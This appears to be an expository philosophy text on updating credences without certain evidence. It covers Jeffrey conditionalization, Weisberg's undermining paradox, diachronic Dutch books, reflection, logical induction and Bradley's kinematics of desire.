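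The first look multiplied the odds on red by 81. By Wagner's theorem, the order doesn't matter only if the same look also multiplies them by 81 after you have noticed the fittings. You would then end with a probability of .9 for red, even though you know that everything in the room looks red.

Rigidity causes trouble in the first order too. Before you saw the bean, its colour and the tint of the light were independent for you. Your credence in a tint was, say, .01 whether or not the bean was red. Rigidity keeps it at .01 in both cases after you look, so the two propositions are still independent, and learning that the light is tinted cannot lower your credence in red from .9. In Weisberg's terms, the rule does not allow a later discovery to undercut the support an experience gave.

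Ordinary conditionalization has the same difficulty. If the look of the bean always makes you certain that it is red, the tint cannot matter. You could instead become certain only that the bean looks red, but a neurologist could tell you that you are a poor judge of how things look to you. If the proposition you conditionalize on depends on what you already believe, the order of your updates can matter.

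Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg had applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails. On a suitable partition, he argued, later discoveries can undercut earlier support. It is easy to construct one for the jelly bean. Suppose that a red bean is sure to look red, that any bean is sure to look red under the tinted light, and that a bean of another colour has a 1 in 81 chance of looking red in ordinary light. The look then supports the four combinations of colour and light in these proportions:

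| Possibility | Before the look | Relative support from the look | After the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, ordinary light | .099 | 81 | .825 |
| Not red, ordinary light | .891 | 1 | .092 |
| Red, tinted light | .001 | 81 | .008 |
| Not red, tinted light | .009 | 81 | .075 |

Your credence in red rises to about .83, and your credence in a tint rises from .01 to about .08, since a tint would explain what you saw. If you then learn that the light is tinted, your credence in red falls to .1. If you learn about the tint first, only the last two rows remain. The look supports them equally, so your credence in red stays at .1. The four numbers in the third column are the same in either order, as Wagner's theorem requires, but their effect on your credence in red depends on what you believe about the light.

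This solves the case as described, but Weisberg had in mind a more demanding doctrine, which he calls holism. It holds that for any experience and any proposition, some further belief could undercut the support the experience gives the proposition. The telephone call from the neurologist would require a partition with eight cells, and a doubt about whether the caller was really a neurologist would require sixteen. He grants that a sufficiently fine partition can represent any change, but he objects that the choice of partition and inputs then determines the whole result and Jeffrey's rule contributes nothing.

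Franz Huber sides with Wagner. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (2014), he argues that undermining of this kind is no problem for Jeffrey's rule, or for two rival theories of degrees of belief that Weisberg had since criticized on the same grounds. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument in a 2014 paper. He traces the failure to evidence whose content depends on which background theory is true, and proposes an update rule for such evidence. The rule reduces to conditionalization when the evidence does not depend on theory.

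The four-cell table shows that order independence and sensitivity to background beliefs are compatible. It does not help someone who has never considered that the light might be tinted, and so has no credence to put in the last two rows. Ann, the employer who had not foreseen a badly written letter, has a similar problem.

### Is there a hidden observation?

The third column of that table looks like a list of ordinary conditional probabilities that the bean would look just as it did, given its colour and the light. This suggests a defence of conditionalization. Perhaps the shopkeeper who moved to .70 was certain that the cloth looked exactly the way it did, and conditionalized on that even though he could not put it into words.

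Pettigrew and Weisberg show how this would work by extending the person's credences to include E*, a proposition that describes every relevant feature of the experience. We set the probability of E* given each cell so that the ratios of these probabilities match Field's β. Conditionalizing on E* then gives the same credences over the cells as Field's rule does. It also gives the same credences in all other propositions, provided E* doesn't affect their probability once we know which cell is true. In the shopkeeper's case, once the colour of the cloth is given, its exact look must not change the probability of a sale.

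Diaconis and Zabell proved that such an extension is possible if and only if no ratio of new to old credence exceeds some fixed number. We can then add a proposition E* so that conditionalizing on it produces the new credences. Dividing each of the shopkeeper's ratios (7/3, 5/6 and 1/8) by the largest gives suitable probabilities for E*: 1 if the cloth is green, 5/14 if it is blue and 3/56 if it is violet. E* then has an old probability of 3/7, and conditionalizing on it gives .70, .25 and .05.

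The limit is necessary because the old probability of "green and E*" cannot exceed that of "green". Conditionalizing on a proposition with a probability of 3/7 can therefore multiply a credence by at most 7/3. With infinitely many possibilities, the ratio of new to old credence may grow without limit. Suppose someone's credence that a wardrobe contains exactly n moths changes from 2/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The ratio grows by half with each extra moth, so conditionalizing on a proposition with a positive probability could not have produced the change.

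Jeffrey could accept the theorem, because it does not show that the shopkeeper conditionalized. We worked out 5/14 and 3/56 from his new credences, and he had no such probabilities beforehand. Jeffrey also dismissed as hocus-pocus the idea of a sharp boundary between an outer event and an inner observation of it. The eye and the brain process a signal in many stages, any of which can introduce errors, and it is hard to pick the stage at which the person becomes certain.

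Defenders of conditionalization can answer that a boundary need not be sharp in nature to be useful in a theory. The designer of a machine with a camera, for example, may treat the camera's data as certain and everything about the scene as uncertain. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that a person's sensory system could similarly represent the features of an experience and supply the probabilities that Bayes' theorem needs. Perception may well work this way, but the shopkeeper himself would still be as Jeffrey described him, with new credences in the colours and no access to the proposition that would justify them. The defence also explains less about changes of mind without any observation, as when a mathematician still working on a conjecture slowly becomes more confident that it is true.

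### Imperfect sensors

Even if we can always add a hidden observation afterwards, we still want to know which new credences an experience should produce. Weisberg calls this the inputs problem. He reports that Jeffrey and others thought the inputs came from involuntary processes that are neither rational nor irrational. But Weisberg points out that someone who becomes more confident in Marxism because he smells strawberries is surely making a mistake.

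In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Wolfgang Schwarz summarizes his 2018 account of how an ideally rational agent with imperfect sensors would work. His example is an agent with a good but imperfect temperature sensor. We give the agent credences in additional, "imaginary" propositions, and connect these propositions to the sensor so that each sensor state makes the agent certain of one of them. Suppose the agent starts with equal credences in "warm" and "cold", and the sensor then makes it certain of an imaginary proposition that it had considered four times as likely given "warm" as given "cold". Its credence in "warm" rises to .8. The agent has conditionalized on the imaginary proposition, but its credences about the temperature have changed as they would under Jeffrey's rule.

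This proposal uses the hidden observation without requiring the agent to be certain of anything about the world. It also offers a solution to the inputs problem, since the new credences follow from the agent's prior beliefs about how the imaginary propositions relate to real ones, which could include beliefs about tinted light. The proposal leaves open what makes those prior beliefs reasonable, but any Bayesian faces the same question about priors.

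In *Updating Without Evidence* (2023), Yoaav Isaacs and Jeffrey Sanford Russell instead look for the updating plan that an agent with imperfect sensitivity to the world should expect to make its credences most accurate. Credences are more accurate the closer they are to 1 in truths and to 0 in falsehoods. Believing all and only truths would be ideal, but an agent that tries to do this can only guess which possibility is actual. Isaacs and Russell therefore compare plans by how accurate the agent can expect to be when its attempts to follow them may go wrong.

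In a case from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, someone walks into the room. You always recognise your friend, but you sometimes mistake a stranger for her. Suppose your friend and a stranger are equally likely to come in, and you mistake half of all strangers for your friend. Of every four visitors, on average, two are your friend, one is a stranger you mistake for her, and one is a stranger you don't. On some accounts of evidence, when your friend walks in, your evidence is that she is your friend, and conditionalizing on it would make you certain of this. But you cannot reliably follow a policy of being certain only when the visitor is your friend, because you mistake some strangers for her. The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that the visitor is your friend when it seems to be her, and to be certain that it is a stranger otherwise.

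Schwarz agrees with this verdict but has reservations about the general theory. He sees no reason to think that every available way of updating amounts to applying a rule to a guess about which possibility is actual, and he finds the restrictions behind their proofs implausible. He also objects to their treatment of an agent who can only have credences of 0, .5 or 1. If the evidence supports a proposition to degree .8, he argues, all three credences are wrong, even if one of them is the best available. An imperfect thermometer, by contrast, doesn't make an agent irrational. He admits that his own proposal is also incomplete here, since he has no precise account of which updates are available to an agent with imperfect sensors, and so no proof that the update he proposes is the most accurate.

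### Caring about accuracy

Appeals to accuracy also leave it unclear why anyone should update at all. On the standard measures of accuracy, called proper, a person with coherent credences always expects her own to be more accurate than any alternative. If she cares only about accuracy and judges every option by her present credences, she will never change her mind unless something else first disturbs those credences.

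Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, proposes that learning changes what a person values. When she learns E, it becomes rational for her to stop caring how accurate her credences are in the possibilities where E is false. She then looks for the credences with the greatest expected value by her new standard, which are her old credences conditional on E.

Suppose the shopkeeper has credences of .30 in green, .30 in blue and .40 in violet, then learns for certain that the cloth is not violet. He now cares only about how accurate he would be if the cloth were green or blue, and he gives each case a weight of .30. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are his old credences conditional on "not violet". Under a proper measure of accuracy, he maximises his weighted accuracy by adopting those conditional credences, so he moves to .50 in green, .50 in blue and 0 in violet.

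On the usual account, he stops caring about the violet possibility because he has become certain that it is false. Gallow reverses this explanation and compares learning with other experiences that can make it rational to change one's values. For example, tasting Vegemite can give someone a reason to value foods that contain it.

One can object that the shopkeeper still had a credence of .40 in violet, so he had no reason to stop caring about accuracy in the case where the cloth is violet. Gallow answers that learning the cloth was not violet gave the shopkeeper a reason. But if learning this can justify a change in what he cares about, it is not obvious why it could not justify the change in his credence directly. Gallow replies that a direct justification would need a separate norm about evidence and belief, whereas he wants to explain rational belief entirely by the pursuit of accuracy.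 He acknowledges that his account still needs a norm about evidence, but this norm governs how the shopkeeper values accuracy.

Gallow discusses only cases where someone learns a proposition, but the mathematics extends to uncertain updates. By candlelight, the shopkeeper could keep caring fully about accuracy if the cloth is green, care 5/14 as much if it is blue, and care 3/56 as much if it is violet. Maximizing expected value would then give him credences of .70 in green, .25 in blue and .05 in violet. These weights equal the probabilities of E* in the Diaconis and Zabell construction. It is easier to believe that dim light made the look of the cloth 5/14 as likely for blue as for green than that it made him care 5/14 as much about being right if the cloth is blue. The extension therefore gives the right credences but seems to get the direction of explanation wrong.

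### Evidence as a bid

All these proposals treat an input as something that comes from outside and that the person's other beliefs must accommodate. In 2025 the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed dropping the distinction between evidence and hypotheses. He compares credences to prices in a prediction market, where a ticket pays one dollar if a proposition is true. In an ordinary prediction market, traders predict and a judge settles the bets. Demski treats the judge as one more trader, with unlimited money, who pushes the price to a dollar or to zero. Other traders could push less forcefully, for example by buying whenever the price falls below 3 cents and selling whenever it rises above 5.

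Some traders try to profit by predicting future prices, so they resemble hypotheses. Others spend money to bring the price into line with something they have noticed, so they resemble evidence. Many do some of both. Demski calls all of them "judgements". His best example is a philosophical intuition, which counts for or against a theory but which we may give up if enough other considerations weigh against it.

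This fits the jelly bean example well. The bean's appearance acts like a trader who bids up the price of "red". When the person notices the tinted light, other traders sell and the price falls. The person doesn't have to assign each experience a permanent factor or use a partition that allows for the tint in advance. But they lose the simple arithmetic of virtual evidence, because each price now depends on how all the bids balance.

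The analogy also doesn't settle how much money each trader should have. A trader with unlimited funds can hold a price at any level, which Demski thinks is harmless when the trader only enforces proofs and never reverses itself. When a trader is fallible, such as someone's eyesight or a philosophical intuition, we need a reason for how much we trust it. Demski accepts that whether we regard a trader as a source of evidence depends partly on our own judgement of it.

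## What coherence requires when no rule fixes the next belief

Jeffrey allowed that a person may sometimes change her mind without following his rule or any other. The laws of probability constrain her credences before and after such a change, but not how the earlier credences relate to the later ones. They would allow her credence in a claim to move from .1 to .9 and back every day. Philosophers have looked for a constraint linking the two by considering bets made at different times.

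### A bet against an announced plan

On Monday, Nora's credence that it will rain on Friday (E) is .5, and her credence that a certain horse will win on Saturday (H), given rain, is .6. She has announced that if it rains, her credence in H will be .4. Conditionalization would require .6.

David Lewis worked out how a bookie could profit from this, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. On Monday the bookie sells Nora three tickets at prices she considers fair. The first pays $1 if it rains and the horse wins. Her credence in that is .5 × .6 = .30, so she pays 30 cents. The second costs 30 cents and pays 60 cents if it stays dry. The third costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if it rains. If it rains, the first ticket becomes a bet on the horse alone, and the bookie offers to buy it back on Friday at Nora's new price of 40 cents.

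| | Dry Friday | Wet Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | −70 | −70 |
| Second ticket pays | +60 | 0 |
| Third ticket pays | 0 | +20 |
| Nora sells back the first ticket | 0 | +40 |
| Total in cents | −10 | −10 |

The first two tickets together are a 60-cent bet on the horse that is called off if the day stays dry. Nora buys this bet at 60 cents and sells it at 40, so she loses 20 cents, but only if it rains. The third ticket spreads the loss so that she loses money whether or not it rains. In general, the bookie can guarantee himself a profit equal to her credence in E times the gap between her planned credence and her conditional one, which here is .5 × .2, or 10 cents. If she had announced a credence above .6, he would have bought the first two tickets from her instead of selling them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that a bookie who knows only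 what the bettor knows has no such scheme against a bettor who plans to conditionalize.

A similar argument applies when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose Nora will look at the sky on Thursday evening, which might leave her credence in rain anywhere between .1 and .9. She has announced that, whatever she sees, her credence in the horse given rain will be .4. The bookie sells her the same three tickets on Monday. On Thursday he pays her 40 cents for a bet on the horse, which they will cancel if Friday is dry. She again loses 10 cents in every case. So if she knows in advance what a conditional credence will be after an update, it should equal her current one, which is the rigidity that Jeffrey's rule requires.

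### Dropping the plan

The bookie needed to know on Monday that Nora would end up below .6. Suppose instead that she has announced nothing and has no idea what she will think. He sells her the three tickets, it rains, and she arrives at .8 after going over the horse's record on soft ground. He now has to pay 80 cents for the first ticket, and she finishes 30 cents ahead. If he had bet the other way on Monday, he would have lost money whenever her credence fell. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that someone who adopts a rule for changing her mind must adopt conditionalization, but that nobody is obliged to adopt a rule.

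A bookie's profit reveals a fault in Nora's credences only if she knew enough herself to have seen it coming. Perhaps something in her head determines that a wet Friday will lead her to .8, and a bookie who had studied her closely would know what it was and make money from her. But a bookie who had bribed the jockey would make money from even the strictest conditionalizer. Nora's lack of a plan therefore protects her from this charge of incoherence.

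This protection is limited. If she has already thought about how rain would affect the horse's chances, she probably has something close to a plan. Even if she has no plan, she may still have expectations about what she will come to think, and a second betting argument requires only that she have them.

### The expectation condition

Let X be the proposition that the local racecourse will close next year. Nora's credence in X is .6. She plans to spend a week thinking about it. She doesn't know what her credence will be then, but her expectation of it is .5.

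The bookie now deals in two tickets. One pays $1 if the racecourse closes. The other pays out in a week, and the amount in dollars is Nora's credence at that time that the racecourse will close. If her credence is then .9, for example, the ticket pays 90 cents. Today she values the first ticket at 60 cents and the second at 50, so the bookie sells her the first and buys the second from her at those prices, which leaves her 10 cents down.

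Suppose that a week later her credence is .9. She owes the bookie 90 cents on the second ticket, and he buys the first one back for 90 cents, which she now considers a fair price. If her credence is .1, she owes him 10 cents and he pays her 10 cents. The two payments cancel whatever her credence is, so the bookie doesn't need to predict it, and she has lost 10 cents for certain.

To avoid this, her present credence must equal her present expectation of her future credence. This is the expectation condition. It is also called the martingale property, because a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current one. The statistician Michael Goldstein published an argument for it in 1983.

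Conditionalizers satisfy the condition automatically. If Nora's credence in the horse is .6 given rain and .2 given a dry day, and her credence in rain is .5, her credence in the horse is now .4, which is also the average of the two credences she might have on Friday. Someone without a rule has no such guarantee, so the condition acts as a separate constraint on what he expects his later credences to be. It does not forbid any particular change. The shopkeeper may go from .30 to .70 in green by candlelight, provided he did not expect to. If he thought beforehand that there was a 1/3 chance of ending at .70, then his credence in the remaining cases had to average .10, since (1/3 × .70) + (2/3 × .10) = .30.

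Suppose Nora no longer announces a plan for a wet Friday, but expects that if it rains, her credence in the horse will average .4. The bookie sells her the ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the horse wins, for 30 cents. He then buys from her a ticket that pays, if it rains, a dollar amount equal to her Friday credence in the horse. She values this ticket at .5 × .4, or 20 cents, and sells it for that, so she is 10 cents down. If Friday is dry, both tickets are worthless and she stays 10 cents down. If it rains, the bookie buys back the first ticket for exactly what she owes him on the second, and she has still lost 10 cents. Without a plan, Nora is free to make any single update, but she must still expect her updates to agree on average with her conditional credences.

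The standard depends on her own expectations, so it is weak in some cases. The shopkeeper who needed money and talked himself from .56 to .95 in a sale violates the condition if he knows he is prone to this, because he should have expected the rise. If he has no idea that he does it, the bookie cannot exploit the change.

A sure loss alone does not prove that Nora is irrational when her prices at different times disagree. The philosopher David Christensen pointed out that a bookie can profit in the same way from a married couple. If Nora's credence is .6 and her husband's is .4, the bookie sells to her and buys from him, and the household loses 20 cents on every ticket. Few people would conclude that spouses must have the same credences. But Nora normally regards her future credence, unlike her husband's, as her present one improved by further thought or evidence. When she does, it makes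 no sense for her to expect her credence to fall without lowering it now. She has no reason to obey the condition if she expects to be drunk at the later time.

### Self-trust

Self-trust is a stronger requirement. It requires that Nora's present credence in X, conditional on her future credence in X being y, equal y. Van Fraassen defended this requirement in 1984 under the name "reflection", and Skyrms made it part of a theory of learning for people who follow no fixed rule.

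Self-trust implies the expectation condition. Nora's present credence in X is the average of her credences in X conditional on each value her future credence in X might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each value is. Self-trust requires each of these conditional credences to equal the value it is conditional on. So her present credence is the weighted average of the possible future values, which is her expected future credence.

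The reverse does not hold. Suppose Nora's credence in X is .5, and she thinks she is equally likely to end the week at .9 or .1. Her expected future credence is also .5, so she satisfies the expectation condition. But she thinks she tends to get carried away. Conditional on ending at .9, she gives X a probability of only .6, and conditional on ending at .1, she gives it .4. These average .5, which fits her present credence. Yet they differ from .9 and .1, so she does not trust either of the opinions she might reach.

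A bookie can exploit this too, using Lewis's scheme with E as the proposition that Nora's credence in X will be .9. She gives E a probability of .5, and her credence in X given E is .6. If E is true, her credence in X will be .9 instead, and the gap of .3 lets him guarantee himself 15 cents. Lewis's argument required Nora to have announced what she would think if E were true. Here E itself specifies her later credence, so she cannot avoid the loss by having no plan.

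### Expecting to settle down

If Nora satisfies the expectation condition at every stage, given everything she has thought up to then, she must also expect to stop changing her mind. If she starts at .5, she can never move more than .5 from there, so the expected square of her total change is at most .25. Because she can never predict the direction of her next change from her earlier ones, the expected squares of the separate changes add up to the expected square of the total. However long she goes on, she should expect at most 25 changes of .1 or more, since 25 × .1² = .25.

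A longer argument of the same kind rules out slow swings made up of many small changes. The martingale convergence theorem shows that her credence in X will approach some fixed value with probability 1. Skyrms and Zabell used theorems of this kind to show that radical probabilism is less permissive than it looks. Any one change of mind may be unplanned and unexplained, but a coherent person is certain that her opinions will eventually settle.

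The probability in the theorem is Nora's own, however. She is certain that she will settle, and that does not guarantee that she will.

Demski illustrates the gap with an agent that watches repeated tosses of a coin. It considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and starts with a credence of .5 in each. Every head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and every tail halves them, so the agent's credences depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

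| Heads minus tails | Credence in the 2/3 hypothesis | Credence that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | .03 | .34 |
| −1 | .33 | .44 |
| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .67 | .56 |
| 5 | .97 | .66 |

The agent conditionalizes perfectly and satisfies the expectation condition. When heads are one ahead, for example, its credence in the 2/3 hypothesis is .67. Another head would raise this to .80, and a tail would lower it to .50. The agent's credences in those two outcomes are 5/9 and 4/9, so the weighted average of its possible next credences is .67, which equals its current credence. The agent is also certain that its credence will settle, because under either hypothesis one side's lead keeps growing in the long run.

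But the coin is fair, so the difference between heads and tails is as likely to rise as to fall with each toss, and with probability 1 it returns to the value in every row of the table infinitely often. The agent's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis therefore keeps rising above .9 and falling below .1. The agent would predict the tosses better if it learned to distrust these swings and kept its credence near .5.

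A defender of conditionalization can reply that the agent's trouble comes from a bad starting point, because it gave the fair coin a probability of zero. If we add the fair coin to its hypotheses, its beliefs will settle. We can also add every other possible bias. Demski answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The proportion of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever, and the agent keeps changing its mind about which side the coin favours. We could add this sequence to its hypotheses too, but Demski could then construct another. He thinks the defender cannot include every hypothesis, because no agent can have a hypothesis that fully describes a world containing itself.

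The demand that credences settle in the actual world, whatever it is like, therefore goes beyond coherence. There is still a betting argument for it. A trader could buy a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis from the agent whenever the price is below 10 cents, and sell it back whenever the price is above 90. He makes at least 80 cents on each swing, so his gains are unlimited if the price keeps swinging, and he never risks more than the 10 cents he paid for the ticket he holds. This is not a Dutch book in Lewis's sense, because nothing guarantees in advance that the price will swing back.

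Calibration is similar. A person is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims she gives a credence of .8 are true, and likewise for other credences. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The agent with the coin is also certain that it will be calibrated, but whenever heads are five or more ahead, it gives heads a probability of about .66, and only half of those tosses land heads. A trader who sold it tickets on heads then would make about 16 cents a toss on average, though he might lose on any one toss.

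### Changing one's mind by thinking

Nora escaped Lewis's bookie because she did not know how she would react to rain. Mathematics provides a better motive than Nora's case for building a theory of rationality around people who cannot say what they will think. Someone who knows how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π but has not done it is uncertain about the digit, and she can become less uncertain by thinking, without making any new observations.

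Probability theory rules out this kind of uncertainty. It requires a person to be at least as confident in a consequence of a claim as in the claim itself, and a mathematical truth is a logical consequence of every claim. If the digit is a 7, a coherent person must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

She also can't plan all her updates. She can plan to become certain if the calculation gives a 7, but many changes of opinion in mathematics are harder to plan. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues say that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Hardly anyone could have said beforehand how much such a proof should count for. She couldn't work out in advance how she would respond to every line of thought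 without following each one.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the Dutch book with a weaker test that a reasoner with limited time can pass. They imagine a reasoner whose credences are the prices in a market like Demski's, where the tickets, called shares, are on mathematical sentences. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, at which it must buy or sell, while a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

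The traders are computer programs that specify each day how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains do not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day, its losses can never exceed what it spent before the proof appeared. Every share it buys after that earns 50 cents, so its possible gains have no limit.

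A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and that a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every case not yet ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far.

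A reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the criterion as a partial solution to a problem with probability theory, which assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of what they believe.

### Finding prices that nobody can beat

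It is not obvious that any reasoner could meet the criterion, because the prices depend on what the traders will do and the traders respond to the prices. The proof that a reasoner can meet it starts by considering a single day.

Suppose one trader buys 2 × (.7 − price) shares of a sentence and another buys .4 − price, where a negative number means selling. At a price of .5, the first buys .4 of a share and the second sells .1, so together they want to buy .3. The reasoner adds this net demand to the price, which gives .8. At a price of .6, the first buys .2 and the second sells .2, so net demand is zero and the price doesn't change. The reasoner should publish .6 because it is a fixed point.

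With many sentences, the price of one can affect the demand for another, so the reasoner has to find all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist if the traders' orders change continuously with the prices. At a fixed point, the traders as a group buy a sentence only if it costs $1 and sell it only if it costs nothing, so they cannot profit, whichever sentences are true. The orders must be continuous because a trader who buys at any price below $0.50 and sells at $0.50 or above might leave no price at which demand is zero.

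The remaining problem is that there are infinitely many efficient traders. The algorithm lists them all and admits one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back any order that could take a copy over its budget. Then it combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the copies' worst losses add up to no more than $2.

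On day n the reasoner searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's orders. Its total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. That copy has a fixed share of the combined trader, so its unlimited gains would eventually outweigh the $2 and push the total past $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

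A logical inductor follows a fixed algorithm, yet it cannot foresee its own updates, because the only way to find out tomorrow's prices is to compute them. This answers the objection that some mechanism in Nora's head must produce her updates. A rule gives her no plan if she cannot work out what it will produce. The criterion protects the reasoner only against efficient traders, however, so a trader with enough computing power to prove the theorems first could still take the reasoner's money.

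### What holds only in the limit

Many good properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion by the same argument. If an inductor lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit that inductor. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever, as with Demski's coin. The prices converge whichever theorems the deductive process publishes, even if the reasoner didn't start with the right hypothesis. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

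Prices can become accurate long before the sentences are proved. Suppose an efficient program produces one provable sentence a day, but the proofs get longer so quickly that the deductive process falls further and further behind. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. If nobody can efficiently predict certain digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

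Calibration is guaranteed only when the proportion of true sentences converges. Take the sentences in an efficiently generated sequence that the reasoner prices near 80 cents, and assume that each can be proved or refuted. If the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which it may not converge. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A reasoner should price each of them at 50 cents. After a block of a billion true sentences, those prices will look far too low, and after a later block of false ones they may look far too high.

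All these statements are about the long run, which can be very long. No computable function gives, for each provable sentence, a day by which its price will have come within a chosen distance of $1. Such a function would let us decide mechanically which sentences are provable, which is impossible. One could also replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, since no trader can make unlimited gains in a million days. So a person can't use the criterion to judge whether today's change of mind was reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

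The expectation condition holds in the same form. If an efficient program produces a sequence of sentences, the gap between today's price for today's sentence and today's expectation of its price on a given later day shrinks towards zero as the days pass. In the limit, a logical inductor therefore does not expect its prices to rise or fall, but on any particular day the gap may be sizeable.

Self-trust needs a further change. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner that can read your credences exactly. The friend asks how confident you are in this claim: "At ten tomorrow morning, your credence in this claim will be below .8." If you suppose that your credence at ten will be exactly .8, the claim is false, so your credence in it on that supposition should be 0. If you suppose that it will be .7, the claim is true, so your credence on that supposition should be 1. Self-trust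 would instead require a credence of .8 in the first case and .7 in the second.

A logical inductor's price for such a sentence gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of self-trust that uses blurred thresholds. The reasoner's present credence in a sentence, on the supposition that its later price for that sentence will be above some level, is at least about that level. The threshold is blurred because the supposition counts for more and more as the price passes the level. The reasoner's credence in the friend's claim is roughly .8 on the supposition that its later credence will be extremely close to .8, but close to 0 on the supposition that its later credence will be exactly .8. The reasoner can know that its later credence in such a claim will be mistaken and still have no general reason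 to distrust its later thinking.

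## A Jeffrey-style rule for changes in desire

Jeffrey wrote far less about changes in desire than about changes in belief. His main discussion, *A note on the kinematics of preference* (Jeffrey 1977), is seven pages long and responds to a puzzle from Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn about what happens to an action's desirability once someone has decided on it.

### Deciding to take a post

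Suppose Ruth has qualified as a teacher and a rural school has offered her a post. A tautology, such as "Ruth will take the post or she won't", is never news, so we can set its desirability at 0. Good prospects then have positive values and bad ones negative. Ruth gives taking the post a desirability of 1.8 and turning it down −0.6, and her credence that she will take it is .25. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of the tautology is the average of these two values, weighted by her credences, which is (.25 × 1.8) + (.75 × −0.6) = 0.

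Now she decides to take the post and is sure that nothing will stop her. Her credence that she will take it is 1, so the average has only one term, and taking the post must be exactly as desirable as a tautology. Choosing the post seems to have made her indifferent to it.

Jeffrey did not think this should make her hesitate, because "that indifference is predicated on the very fact that you are enacting" the choice. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, traces the puzzle to a confusion between Ruth's state of mind before and after she decides. He also calculates how desirable each option is to her while she is still deliberating. Suppose her credence that she will take the post has risen only to .9. By her old values, her prospects now average (.9 × 1.8) + (.1 × −0.6) = 1.56. To keep the tautology at 0, Bradley subtracts this gain from both options, which leaves 0.24 for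 taking the post and −2.16 for turning it down. Taking the post is less exciting as news because she already expects to do it. But it is still 2.4 better than the alternative, as it was at the start, and that difference is her reason for taking it.

In this case a change in belief accounts for the whole change in desirability. Bradley has developed the subject much further. In *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* he applied rules for updating beliefs to changes in preference. In 2007 he stated a rule that also covers changes in desire, and in *Preference Kinematics* (2009) he explained changes of preference by changes in belief, desire or both across a partition. He treats a new preference as a judgement, much as Jeffrey treated the opinion of the person listening to the Shakespeare recording. He does not think it has to follow mechanically from adding information to fixed intrinsic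 desires.

### Desires on a supposition

Jeffrey's rule for belief holds conditional credences fixed, so a similar rule for desire needs something conditional to hold fixed. Bradley uses conditional desirability, which is how much better or worse A becomes if X is true as well:

V(X given A) = V(X and A) − V(A).

His example is a picnic with friends. The sun and the picnic each make the other better, so the news that you will have both is worth more than the two pieces of news taken separately. Its value equals the value of learning that it will be sunny plus the value of then learning that you will have the picnic.

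Bradley defends the formula with a money pump, which he admits is rough because nobody can buy the truth of a proposition. Suppose you would pay $3 for sun and, given sun, $5 for a picnic, but $10 for the two together. A trader could sell you both for $10, then buy back the picnic for $5 and the sun for $3. You would have neither and would have lost $2. If you valued the pair at less than $8, the trader would sell you the two separately and buy them back together.

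Conditional desirability is a present attitude. In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley distinguished it from the attitude that someone would have after learning that the condition was true. If you prefer white wine to red on the supposition that your hosts are serving fish, you will normally bring white if you phone and learn that they are. But the phone call could also change your preferences in another way, so that your new preference doesn't match your earlier conditional one.

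Several decision theorists, including Jeffrey himself, have instead defined the conditional desirability of X given A as V(X and A). Bradley objects with the case of a woman who decides to get fit and so comes to like the idea of a long walk to work. Suppose the desirability of the walk rises from −1 to 2, and phoning her mother on the way would add 1 both before and after the change. The desirability of walking and phoning then rises from 0 to 3. On the rival definition, the desirability of phoning given the walk has therefore also risen by 3, although she feels the same about phoning her mother as before.

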